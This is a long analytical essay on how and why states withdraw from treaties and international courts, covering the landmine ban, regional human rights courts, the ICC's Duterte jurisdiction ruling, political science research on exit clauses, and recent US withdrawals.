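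Ukraine has a better argument based on self-defence. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its right of self-defence. But the Commission did not mean this to override treaties designed to apply in war, and the landmine ban would do little if members could suspend it whenever they were attacked.

Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. The Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, concluded that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The parties ruled on Ukraine's position within five months, whereas the NPT's members have never ruled on North Korea's. Ukraine's case was easier to decide because the treaty contained no right to suspend, so the parties did not have to assess Ukraine's reasons.

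*Landmine Monitor 2026* found that, despite the ruling, Ukraine was using and producing mines, including types made on 3D printers and dropped from drones. The United States, which never joined the convention, had announced in late 2024 that it would supply Ukraine with mines, months before Ukraine claimed any right to have the banned weapons. The convention's other parties regard Ukraine as still a member and in violation of the treaty.

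### Reasons that nobody reviews

The supreme-interests clause does not seem to have restrained the states that used it. The United States based one withdrawal on possible future threats from other countries and another on a specific Russian violation, and both took effect on schedule. The landmine ban's requirement of a full explanation seems to have done little more to restrain states, since Finland's three-sentence explanation was as effective as Estonia's page-long one. Stating reasons did at least give other governments something to answer. They could see, for example, that Poland and Estonia were worried about Russia and had no quarrel with the other members.

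### How much of the treaty survives

Each of the two missile treaties ended when one state left, because a limit on American and Russian missiles has no purpose if only one country observes it. Helfer notes that some treaties with many parties also end if they lose too many members. For instance, the 1952 convention on women's political rights ends if fewer than six states remain.

However, the number of remaining parties can be misleading. The landmine ban has lost about three per cent of its members, but five of the six NATO countries that border Russia, all except Norway, are now outside it. These five were the members most likely to need mines in a war with Russia, so the ban has lost much of its effect in that region.

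### Leaving before the war starts

If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, the landmine and cluster-munitions bans keep it bound until the conflict is over. Had Poland gone to war with Russia on 19 February 2026, it would have remained bound until the end of the war. A government that fears an attack therefore has a reason to leave while its country is still at peace, since it must give notice at least six months before the attack without knowing when that will be.

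The Lithuanian defence ministry's warning is direct evidence that at least one government reasoned this way. The evidence for landmines is weaker, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland did not cite the wartime rule as a reason in the explanations they sent to the UN. All four also had a practical reason to act early. Finland, for example, will not start making mines until about two years after its exit, so if it had waited for an invasion, it would have had few or no mines of its own to lay even without the wartime rule.

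## Does leaving an international court or human rights treaty end accountability?

The states that left the landmine ban feared a war with Russia, but a government is most likely to want to leave a human rights treaty or criminal court when judges or prosecutors start to examine its actions. Most of these treaties allow withdrawal but preserve claims about earlier events, so the exit date largely determines which acts a court can still judge.

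### What a state can leave

A government can escape some outside scrutiny without leaving everything at once.

| What the state leaves | Examples | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optional declaration or protocol on individual complaints | Rwanda, 2016; Belarus, 2022 | People's right to bring new complaints under it | The duty to respect the rights, and other supervision such as regular reports |
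| A rights convention | Trinidad and Tobago, 1998; Venezuela, 2012 | The convention's duties, and its court's power over later events | Liability for earlier events, and duties under other treaties and customary law |
| A criminal court's founding treaty | Burundi, 2016; the Philippines, 2018 | Most of the court's power over later crimes in the country | Cases already under way |
| A regional organisation | Venezuela, 2017; Russia, 2022 | The state's seat and vote, and sometimes a linked convention | Depends on the region |

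A state that leaves the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also ceases to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Leaving the Organization of American States (OAS) does not by itself end a state's obligations under the American Convention on Human Rights. Nicaragua left the OAS in November 2023 without withdrawing from the convention, so it was still bound by it.

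### North Korea and the covenant without an exit

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, protects rights such as free speech and a fair trial, and has no withdrawal clause. North Korea announced in August 1997 that it was leaving, in protest at a UN human rights body's resolution criticizing it. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

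That October the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, took the stricter view in General Comment 26 that international law does not permit a party to withdraw. The committee inferred that the drafters had left an exit clause out of the covenant on purpose. States can withdraw from the covenant's optional protocol on individual complaints and from its optional procedure for complaints between states, and a UN convention against racial discrimination, adopted a year before the covenant, has an exit clause. The committee also argued that the rights belong to the people living in a country, so a later government cannot take them away.

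The comparison of texts is the better argument, because the nature of the rights can't by itself rule out withdrawal. The American and European conventions protect many of the same rights and let states leave.

General comments do not bind governments, but North Korea later acted as if it were still a party, submitting a report to the committee in 2000 and sending a delegation to discuss it in 2001. Its participation did little for people in the country, where a UN inquiry found evidence of continuing crimes against humanity in 2014.

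A state can leave the complaints protocol on three months' notice, as Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and Belarus have done. Sri Lanka got much the same result without leaving. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the president had lacked the power to accept the complaints procedure (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*). People went on filing complaints, but the government refused to answer them.

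### The Americas

A party to the American Convention can leave on a year's notice, but remains responsible for violations it committed before the exit took effect. The Inter-American Commission examines complaints under the convention first and can send them to the Inter-American Court if the state has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Trinidad and Tobago gave notice on 26 May 1998 because of a conflict over the death penalty. The Privy Council in London, then its highest court of appeal, had ruled in a Jamaican case in 1993 that executing someone after more than about five years on death row would normally be inhuman. Complaints to international bodies used up part of that time. The government asked the commission to decide such complaints faster, but the commission couldn't promise to meet the government's timetable.

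The Inter-American Court ordered Trinidad and Tobago to spare several prisoners while it considered their cases. The country hanged one of them, Joey Ramiah, nine days after its withdrawal took effect in 1999, and another that July. In 2002 the court ruled in favour of 32 prisoners, including Ramiah, on complaints that dated from the country's membership.

Peru tried to leave the Inter-American Court of Human Rights but stay in the American Convention on Human Rights. In May 1999, the court ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom Peruvian military judges had convicted of treason. In July, President Alberto Fujimori's government withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. Two more cases were pending, one about the dismissal of constitutional judges and the other about a television owner who had lost his citizenship. That September, the court held that a state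 could not withdraw its acceptance while remaining in the convention, so Peru would have had to denounce the whole convention and wait a year. After Fujimori fell from power in late 2000, the next government resumed cooperation with the court.

Dominican judges caused a similar conflict. The Inter-American Court had condemned a ruling by the country's Constitutional Tribunal that stripped many Dominicans of Haitian descent of their citizenship. In 2014 the tribunal held that the president had needed Congress's approval to accept the court's jurisdiction in 1999. It also acknowledged that the country could not lawfully withdraw its acceptance while it stayed in the convention. Helfer notes that the country therefore remained bound internationally, although the 2014 ruling might prevent its officials from carrying out the court's judgments.

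Venezuela left the convention itself. It gave notice on 10 September 2012, less than three months after the court ruled against it over the prison conditions of a man convicted in Venezuela of bombing diplomatic buildings. The government accused the court and the commission of bias. Opponents of the exit sued, arguing that Venezuela's constitution gave human rights treaties constitutional rank, so the foreign minister could not withdraw the country from one by letter. The exit took effect internationally in 2013, but the court continued to decide Venezuelan cases about events before that date. In 2017 Venezuela also gave two years' notice that it would leave the OAS.

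Colombia then asked the court what duties a state keeps when it leaves the convention, the OAS or both. The court replied in November 2020 in Advisory Opinion 26. It applied the usual rules on notice periods and past violations. It also said that a departing state must comply with judgments against it and answer for violations that come to light only later. A state that has left the OAS must still carry out the court's decisions.

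Advisory Opinion 26 also asks the remaining members to examine withdrawals and object to those made in bad faith. It lists warning signs, such as an exit that follows an unwelcome judgment or comes during a breakdown of democracy. It calls for open domestic debate before a government leaves. But the opinion cannot stop a state that has followed the convention's exit procedure. It depends on other governments to protest, and they may have few ways to press a state that has already decided to leave.

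### Closing the African Court to individuals

A state that joins the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts cases from the African Commission, other states and African intergovernmental organisations. Individuals and campaign groups can sue the state directly only if it has also filed a special declaration.

Five states have withdrawn that declaration. Rwanda gave notice in February 2016, days before a hearing in a case brought by Victoire Ingabire, an opposition politician imprisoned there. Rwanda said fugitives wanted for the 1994 genocide could misuse the court. The judges held that Rwanda could withdraw the declaration because it was optional, but that it had to give a year's notice and that pending cases would continue. In 2017, they ruled that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's freedom of expression.

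Tanzania, the subject of more cases at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights than any other state, gave notice in November 2019 that it was withdrawing the declaration that let individuals and NGOs sue it there. It said the court had applied the declaration in a way that conflicted with Tanzania's reservations. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew their declarations in spring 2020, both complaining of interference in domestic matters. Côte d'Ivoire announced its decision a week after the court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, who hoped to run for president. Tunisia withdrew its declaration in March 2025, after the court ruled in 2022 that decrees by its president violated democratic rights.

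Withdrawing the declaration did not take any of the five states out of the court, and the African Commission can still bring a case against any of them. However, individuals have brought nearly all of the court's cases, so the declaration mattered most.

### Russia's expulsion

The Council of Europe suspended Russia the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was leaving, and complained that NATO and EU countries had turned the organisation against it. The notice would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the other members expelled Russia on 16 March. The European Court of Human Rights then decided that the European Convention on Human Rights would bind Russia for six more months, until 16 September 2022.

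More than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending at the European Court of Human Rights when Russia's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights ended in September 2022, and the court kept deciding them. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. Russia had already passed a law in June 2022 against carrying out any judgment that became final after 15 March of that year. Applicants can still win a finding that Russia violated their rights, but they have little prospect of compensation while the present government is in power.

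### Notices to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. A member state can leave the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, by giving one year's notice.

| State | Notice | ICC activity at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | October 2016 | Dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president | Revoked in March 2017 |
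| Burundi | October 2016 | Preliminary examination | Left in October 2017 |
| The Gambia | November 2016 | None concerning its own conduct | Revoked in February 2017 |
| The Philippines | March 2018 | Preliminary examination | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Warrant for its ally, Israel's prime minister | Reversed in May 2026 |
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | No public investigation | Due to leave in June 2027 |
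| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | No public investigation | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | Investigation since 2013 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Venezuela | Announced 24 July 2026 | Investigation since 2021 | Exit takes a year from formal notice |

The Gambian government under President Yahya Jammeh accused the International Criminal Court of persecuting Africans and gave notice of withdrawal. Jammeh lost an election weeks later, and his successor, Adama Barrow, revoked the notice.

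South Africa's government had let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country in 2015 despite an ICC warrant. Helfer records that the government cited "conflicting international law obligations" in its withdrawal notice, because it believed al-Bashir also had immunity as a head of state. The opposition Democratic Alliance challenged the notice in court. In February 2017, a month after the Miller ruling in Britain, the High Court held that the government had acted unconstitutionally. South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, and the judges inferred that Parliament must also approve a withdrawal before the government gives notice. The government obeyed and revoked the notice.

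If it had refused, Helfer argues, South Africa would still have left the ICC in October 2017, because a foreign minister's notice usually takes effect under international law whether or not it was constitutional. The act implementing the Rome Statute would nevertheless have remained in South African law. By his count, only 43 of 190 constitutions mention leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits.

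Hungary stayed in the ICC because an election changed its government before its withdrawal took effect. Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the ICC wanted for alleged war crimes in Gaza. Hungary did not arrest him. Orbán said the court had become political, and parliament approved leaving by 134 votes to 37, according to VietNamNet's *Hungary không rút khỏi ICC*. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, but The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* reports that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, reversed the decision in May. The new parliament repealed the withdrawal law by 133 votes to 37, according to Gamereactor's *Hungary decides to stay as a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026), which cites Reuters.

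Burundi's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court took effect in October 2017. The prosecutor had opened a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation, in April 2016, after a violent crackdown on opponents of President Pierre Nkurunziza's third term. The government called the court a tool of Western powers. Two days before the withdrawal took effect, judges secretly authorised an investigation. They held that the court could still prosecute crimes committed while Burundi was a member, and that Burundi had to keep cooperating.

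### How the case against Duterte survived

The prosecutor acted more slowly in the Philippines. Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 promising to kill drug dealers, and thousands of people died in his "war on drugs". The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination in February 2018. Five weeks later Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal, accusing others of politicising human rights, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor did not ask for a full investigation until 2021, more than two years after it took effect.

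The Philippines argued that this was too late. In July 2023 the ICC's Appeals Chamber voted three to two to let the investigation continue, but did not rule on the effect of withdrawal. In *A Not So Clean Break*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority found the government had not properly raised that issue before the lower chamber.

After his arrest, Duterte's lawyers again challenged the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. They relied on Article 12 of the Rome Statute, under which the court can normally act only if the state where the crime happened, or the suspect's own state, is a party. They argued that the state must be a party on the day the judges authorise an investigation. The prosecution relied on Article 127(2), which preserves any matter "already under consideration by the Court" when a withdrawal takes effect. The lawyers replied that this did not cover a preliminary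 examination, and that "the Court" meant the judges, not the prosecutor. They added that the one-year notice period already prevented states from escaping the court's jurisdiction immediately.

A lower chamber ruled against Duterte in October 2025, as did a majority of the Appeals Chamber on 22 April 2026. The appeal judges agreed that a state must normally be a party when the court exercises its powers. But they held that Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute makes an exception for matters already under consideration, and that these include matters under preliminary examination. They also thought that letting a government escape the court's jurisdiction by leaving as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was examining its conduct would defeat the statute's purpose.

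Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze dissented, arguing that a situation comes under consideration only when judges authorise an investigation (Sinaking, 2026, *ICC rejects Duterte's plea, affirms jurisdiction over drug war case*). His rule has the advantage of a clear deadline, which the prosecutor met in Burundi. The majority's rule gives the prosecutor more control, because opening a preliminary examination doesn't require a judge's approval. But under Lordkipanidze's rule, a government could escape a slow or difficult inquiry by leaving the court as soon as the inquiry began.

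The majority's ruling still leaves departing states a way to avoid prosecution. If the prosecutor had not begun an examination before 17 March 2019, the court probably could not have opened a case later on its own authority, even over killings committed while the country was a member. The judges acknowledged that a right to withdraw would mean little if the court could begin new cases indefinitely.

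Duterte went to The Hague because a later Philippine government handed him over. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had long refused to cooperate with the ICC's investigation, but Marcos's alliance with the Duterte family had collapsed. Police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport on 11 March 2025 on an ICC warrant sent through Interpol, and he was in the court's custody the next day. The Philippine Supreme Court had said in 2021 that the country still had a duty to cooperate with the ICC over crimes committed while it was a member.

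The prosecution accuses Duterte of responsibility for at least 76 killings, 19 of them from his time as mayor of Davao City, according to MindaNews' *ICC jurisdiction settled; ruling on Duterte trial expected* (2026). Judges confirmed all three counts of crimes against humanity the day after the jurisdiction ruling, and in September they found him fit to stand trial, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). His trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty (AFP, *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial*, 2026).

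### The Sahel and Venezuela

The Duterte ruling is directly relevant to the latest departures. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the ICC immediately. They called the court "a tool of neocolonial repression", according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). But they did not notify the UN until June 2026, so their year of notice started nine months later than it could have.

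Mali's exit from the International Criminal Court will not stop the investigation that began there in 2013. Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026) says no investigation of Burkina Faso or Niger is public. If the court's prosecutor wants to preserve jurisdiction over crimes in those two countries, the Duterte ruling gives a strong reason to open preliminary examinations before June 2027.

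Venezuela announced its "irrevocable" withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 24 July 2026, but the court said that day that it had not yet received formal notice, according to VietNamNet's *Venezuela rút khỏi Tòa án Hình sự quốc tế*. The ICC prosecutor has been investigating alleged crimes against humanity by Venezuelan officials and soldiers since 2021. *Venezuela notifies UN of start of permanent withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (Gamba, 2026) reports that the investigation continues.

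### Avoiding scrutiny or objecting to bias?

Many of these governments left, or tried to, soon after an adverse ruling or the start of an inquiry. That timing suggests they wanted to avoid scrutiny, but a government might also leave soon after an unfair ruling, so their complaints need to be answered on their merits.

African governments had some grounds for calling the ICC selective. All nine investigations it opened before 2016 were in Africa, though African governments had requested five of them and the UN Security Council two more. The court has since issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, so it no longer pursues only Africans. But China, Russia and the United States, which have not joined the court, can vote in the Security Council to refer other countries to it and can veto referrals to protect themselves and their allies. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria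 in 2014.

Venezuela also alleges that the ICC has a "geographical bias" against Africa and Latin America. Its parliament voted to leave the court in December 2025. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro the next month, and The Straits Times' *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’* describes his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, as a close ally of a US administration that wants to dismantle the court. She may want to leave to please Washington as well as to protect Venezuelan officials.

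Some governments had a real legal problem. Trinidad and Tobago's own courts would block an execution if international bodies took too long, and the government could not control how long they took. South Africa faced an unsettled dispute over whether a visiting president had immunity, and none of its own officials was under investigation. Hungary was also protecting a foreign ally, not its own leaders.

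A government that sincerely objects to a court could withdraw but still cooperate in cases about earlier events, or provide another court that victims could use. The Sahel states have proposed a regional court, according to AFRICA live's *Nach Niger treten nun auch Mali und Burkina Faso aus* (2026). This would make their objection more credible if the court had independent judges and began work before they left. For now, the evidence counts against their sincerity. allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement, points out that their withdrawal notices do not mention the accusations of atrocities against their own forces.

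Kenya's parliament called for an immediate exit from the ICC in 2013, when President Uhuru Kenyatta faced charges there, but he never acted on the motion. Helfer describes the motion as part of a campaign to rally other African governments against the court while Kenya's leaders appeared to cooperate with it. The prosecutor dropped the charges in 2014, saying that Kenya had withheld evidence.

### What exit buys

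A government that expects to commit further abuses benefits from leaving mainly because the court cannot judge those committed after withdrawal takes effect. Duterte stayed in office until June 2022, but the ICC charges against him cannot cover killings after 16 March 2019. The European Court cannot judge what Russia has done in Ukraine since September 2022. Ochoa reports that murders, disappearances and torture have continued in Burundi with almost no punishment since the country left the ICC.

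The ICC can still prosecute some crimes involving non-member states. The Security Council can refer crimes in a non-member state to the court, as it did with Sudan, though any permanent member can veto a referral. The court can also prosecute a non-member's nationals for crimes on a member's territory. Its warrant for Putin concerns the alleged deportation of children from Ukraine, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court can charge him even though Russia has refused to join.

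Leaving gives limited legal protection for past acts, but a government that controls its own police can often shield suspects from arrest. Membership does not guarantee cooperation either. Hungary was still a member of the International Criminal Court when it let Netanyahu leave, whereas the Philippines had been out for six years when it surrendered Duterte. A leader's protection may last only as long as friendly governments stay in power. Fujimori fled Peru in 2000, Chile extradited him in 2007, and a Peruvian court convicted him in 2009 of killings and kidnappings committed while he was president.

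## Do exit rights weaken commitment in practice?

Most exits attract far less attention than the Philippines' departure from the International Criminal Court. Political scientists have studied large numbers of treaties and withdrawals to find out whether a right to leave generally makes states less committed. They have examined which states leave, what they lose by leaving, how negotiators design exit clauses, and whether the design affects who joins.

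### Longer notice where cheating pays

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that the terms of withdrawal clauses vary with the subject of the treaty, which suggests that the clauses are more than boilerplate. According to Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Koremenos and Nau compared 86 agreements, apparently those in their random sample of UN-registered treaties that had a withdrawal clause. Notice periods tended to be longer where a state could gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. According to Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, Koremenos and Nau also argue that treaties are more likely to have a long minimum stay when one state's early departure would make the deal worse for the rest.

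Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, used a larger sample and found that 70 per cent of agreements had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Governments rarely accept a treaty with no planned way out, but they seem to make exit slower when they distrust one another.

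These findings describe what negotiators thought would work, but they do not show that longer notice keeps states in. The 2010 sample is also small for comparing subjects as different as trade and human rights.

### Do easy exits attract members?

If the right to leave is a form of insurance, states should join more readily when leaving is easy. Peacock and colleagues tested whether the notice period affects who signs, using 619 environmental agreements and the signatures states added between 2004 and 2014. Their statistical model accounts for governments' influence on one another, for instance when a treaty with many members attracts more.

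Compared with agreements requiring exactly twelve months' notice, the odds that a state would sign were over ten times higher for those requiring more and about a sixth as high for those requiring less. States apparently preferred agreements that took longer to leave, which makes sense if governments worry more about others quitting than about being stuck themselves. Agreements that specified no notice period, and so perhaps allowed no lawful exit, also attracted fewer signatures than those with twelve months, which fits the insurance theory better.

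The result for long notice is fragile. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice, so a few unusually popular treaties could account for it. When the researchers ran the same model on data from 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures.

Habit may also influence which agreements states sign. A state that had already signed four agreements with a particular notice period had about twice the odds of signing another that a state with only one had. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same officials advise on many treaties and favour wording they know. If so, we may learn little from a signature about how a government weighs its own freedom against other states' reliability.

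### Why a simple comparison misleads

Membership losses in treaties with and without a withdrawal clause are hard to compare, because negotiators choose the clause to suit the treaty. If one group loses more members, the cause may be some other difference between the groups, which statisticians call a selection problem.

Comparing treaties that have a withdrawal clause with those that don't can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 50 treaties on risky subjects that each lose 10 per cent of their members, with or without a clause, and 50 on safe subjects that each lose 2 per cent. Negotiators put a clause in 40 of the risky treaties and 10 of the safe ones. On average, the treaties with a clause lose 8.4 per cent of their members and those without lose 3.6 per cent. The clause seems to more than double the losses, although in this example it has no effect.

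Negotiators do adjust exit terms to suit the partner. Huikuri and Shim read 2,536 bilateral investment treaties and worked out how long each would bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, the treaty bound both sides for longer if the partner was less democratic. They explain that exporters want to lock in governments that might seize their investors' property, but prefer an easier exit for themselves when the partner seems safe. If treaties with strict exit terms had more disputes, the kind of partner involved could therefore be the reason.

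In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that among international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, withdrawal clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. This fits Huysmans's earlier account of why the EU's eastern newcomers wanted Article 50. But states that can be outvoted also have more reason to leave later, regardless of the clause's terms.

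Daßler and colleagues also point out that a clause can restrain a majority without anyone invoking it. A count of withdrawals therefore cannot show whether a clause that no state has used in fifty years has been useless or very effective.

A treaty's lifespan is not a reliable measure of commitment either. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, criticises a study that used it this way. A three-year agreement that everyone obeys may involve more commitment than a permanent one that everyone ignores.

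No study described here isolates the effect of having a withdrawal clause. A better test would follow treaties whose exit rules changed while their subject and members stayed much the same. UNESCO and the EU both added a clause after they were founded, but states left UNESCO both before and after the change, and the EU has lost one member since its clause took effect in 2009. These two cases can't show whether a clause weakens commitment.

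### Which states leave

Research on withdrawals can at least test the fear that governments will leave whenever an obligation becomes inconvenient. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They found no recent rise, especially relative to the growing number of organisations. About half of the states that left later returned.

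States were most likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from the other members' or when they were losing power relative to others. The researchers see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to bargain, which a declining state has reason to make before its position gets worse. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. States were also no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement, though one might expect them to be if they used exit mainly to escape tough rules.

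By one study's estimate, governments carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. This suggests that they use a right to leave more for bargaining than for leaving, though the figure depends on what counts as a threat. The study's list of withdrawals comes mainly from news reports, so it probably misses some quiet departures from small organisations. The results are also correlations between states' circumstances and their exits, so they do not show how the same states would have behaved under a different clause.

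One departure does not usually lead to others, but a powerful state's exit makes them more likely. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight states followed over the next five years, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been copying Britain, or may have shared its view that the agency was not worth the money.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally end international organisations, although losing founding members raises the risk.

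### What leaving costs

If states could leave a treaty lawfully without negative consequences, a withdrawal clause would make their promises much weaker. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) provides the best evidence that lawful exit does have such consequences. Schmidt used UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and concentrated on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that continued to bind the others. In all but two of these cases, the timing of the exit matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, so the study is mainly about states that followed the rules when they left.

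For each exit, Schmidt counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states joined each year. He compared members of the treaty that state had left with similar states outside it, matching them on past cooperation with the departing state, trade, power, democracy and other factors.

His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. In his simplified illustration, members join an average of 1.5 such treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The extra fall of 0.5 among members is the estimated effect of the exit. The subtraction removes any decline in treaty-making common to both groups.

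Over the seven years beginning with a state's exit from a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with that state, relative to non-members, whose behaviour did not change. The reduction was about 5 per cent after one year and nearly 10 per cent after four. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications over the period instead of 368.

Schmidt concludes that withdrawal damages a country's relations with the remaining members but not its general reputation. If governments treated withdrawal as a sign of unreliability, non-members should have reacted too, since they can also see that a state has left. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue that leaving an organisation also reduces trust among outsiders such as market analysts. Both could be right, since investors and treaty-making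 governments have different things to lose.

The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. After exits from economic and security treaties, it also spread to cooperation on other subjects. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt relies partly on a case study for these: France's 1966 exit from an agreement on the status of NATO forces. The allies knew that France intended to leave, yet they were angry and tried to punish it.

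Schmidt looked for a decline in the two years before each exit and found none, which suggests that members were not already drifting away from the departing state. A harder problem for his measure is that a state that joins a convention with a hundred parties is not necessarily choosing to cooperate with any particular one of them. His count also gives a minor technical agreement the same weight as an important one, and the UN records omit states that stopped complying without giving notice.

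A loss of 8 per cent shows that a lawful exit has consequences, but it would hardly deter a government with a strong reason to leave.

### The United States as a test

The United States has recently given more prominent notices of withdrawal than any other country, and its size makes it hard to punish.

| Body | Notice | Exit took effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | October 2018 | Never | Members changed the postal rates, and the US revoked its notice |
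| Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Rejoined on 19 February 2021 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | July 2020 | Never | President Biden revoked the notice in January 2021 |
| WHO | January 2025 | January 2026 | Remains outside |
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | January 2026 | Remains outside |
| UNESCO | July 2025 | Due on 31 December 2026 | Its third exit, after returns in 2003 and 2023 |

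President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set and report their own targets for cutting emissions. The agreement had taken effect the previous November, and no party could give notice in its first three years. The United States gave notice on the first possible day and left after the required further year, on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Biden began the process of rejoining when he took office, and the country was out for only 107 days. If the agreement had required only a year's notice, the country could have been out for more than two and a half years.

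Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit terms largely removed the real impact of the withdrawal. This is true of membership but much less true of climate policy. In the speech announcing the exit, Trump also said the United States would stop working towards its emissions target and stop paying into the UN's Green Climate Fund. The Paris Agreement does not legally oblige a country to meet its target, so the government could abandon the target while still a member.

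The second exit was much faster than the first, when the withdrawal clause had kept the United States in for almost a whole presidential term. Trump ordered it on the day he returned to office, 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year and a week later. The minimum stay no longer delayed withdrawal, because even counted from the American return in 2021 it had run out in February 2024.

The WHO's constitution still has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The 2025 withdrawal order immediately paused American funding, recalled staff and ended participation in talks on a pandemic treaty, so practical cooperation largely ended about a year before membership did. The United States left in January 2026 with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid.

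### More than sixty bodies at once

In February 2025 Trump also ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

The number makes the change look larger than it is. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these were on the list, such as the ones for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list were forums, funds or programmes. Some of the UN entries, including the UN University, do not have states as members, so the United States has no membership to end, though it can stop taking part or paying. It stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto,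 and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

But the list included an important treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Only parties to that convention can join the Paris Agreement. Once the United States is out of both, a future president will have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris, and American lawyers disagree about whether returning to the convention would need a new Senate vote.

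Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that the United States may reverse some of these exits before they take effect, or return later. Their view of withdrawal as bargaining fits the postal case well, since the United States got lower costs and stayed. The 2026 order is a weaker fit because its title describes the bodies as contrary to American interests, which suggests that the government wanted to leave them rather than reform them.

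### Does long notice restrain a government that means to go?

The government that gave notice changed its mind during the notice period in only one of these American cases, when it got what it wanted from the postal union. The notice periods also did little to preserve cooperation. Their main effect was to give a different government time to take over, as also happened in The Gambia and Hungary, which both stayed in the International Criminal Court. Biden could revoke the first WHO notice because the one-year notice period had not ended. The notices of January 2025 expired three years before the next presidential term.

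The length of a notice period matters most where political parties disagree sharply about a treaty. The Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites polling in which 67 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80 per cent of Democrats opposed leaving. With such a divide, a one-year notice period protects American membership only if an election falls near its end. A four-year period would always include a presidential election, but it would also force the other members to keep dealing with a government that had already stopped cooperating.

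### Did the United States pay for leaving?

Some partners were angry. Schmidt quotes Gebru Jember Endalew, who chaired the group of least developed countries in the climate talks, as calling the first US exit from the Paris Agreement a "betrayal". But the United States was still able to rejoin, because any party to the climate convention can join the agreement thirty days after depositing its papers, and the other members cannot refuse or set conditions.

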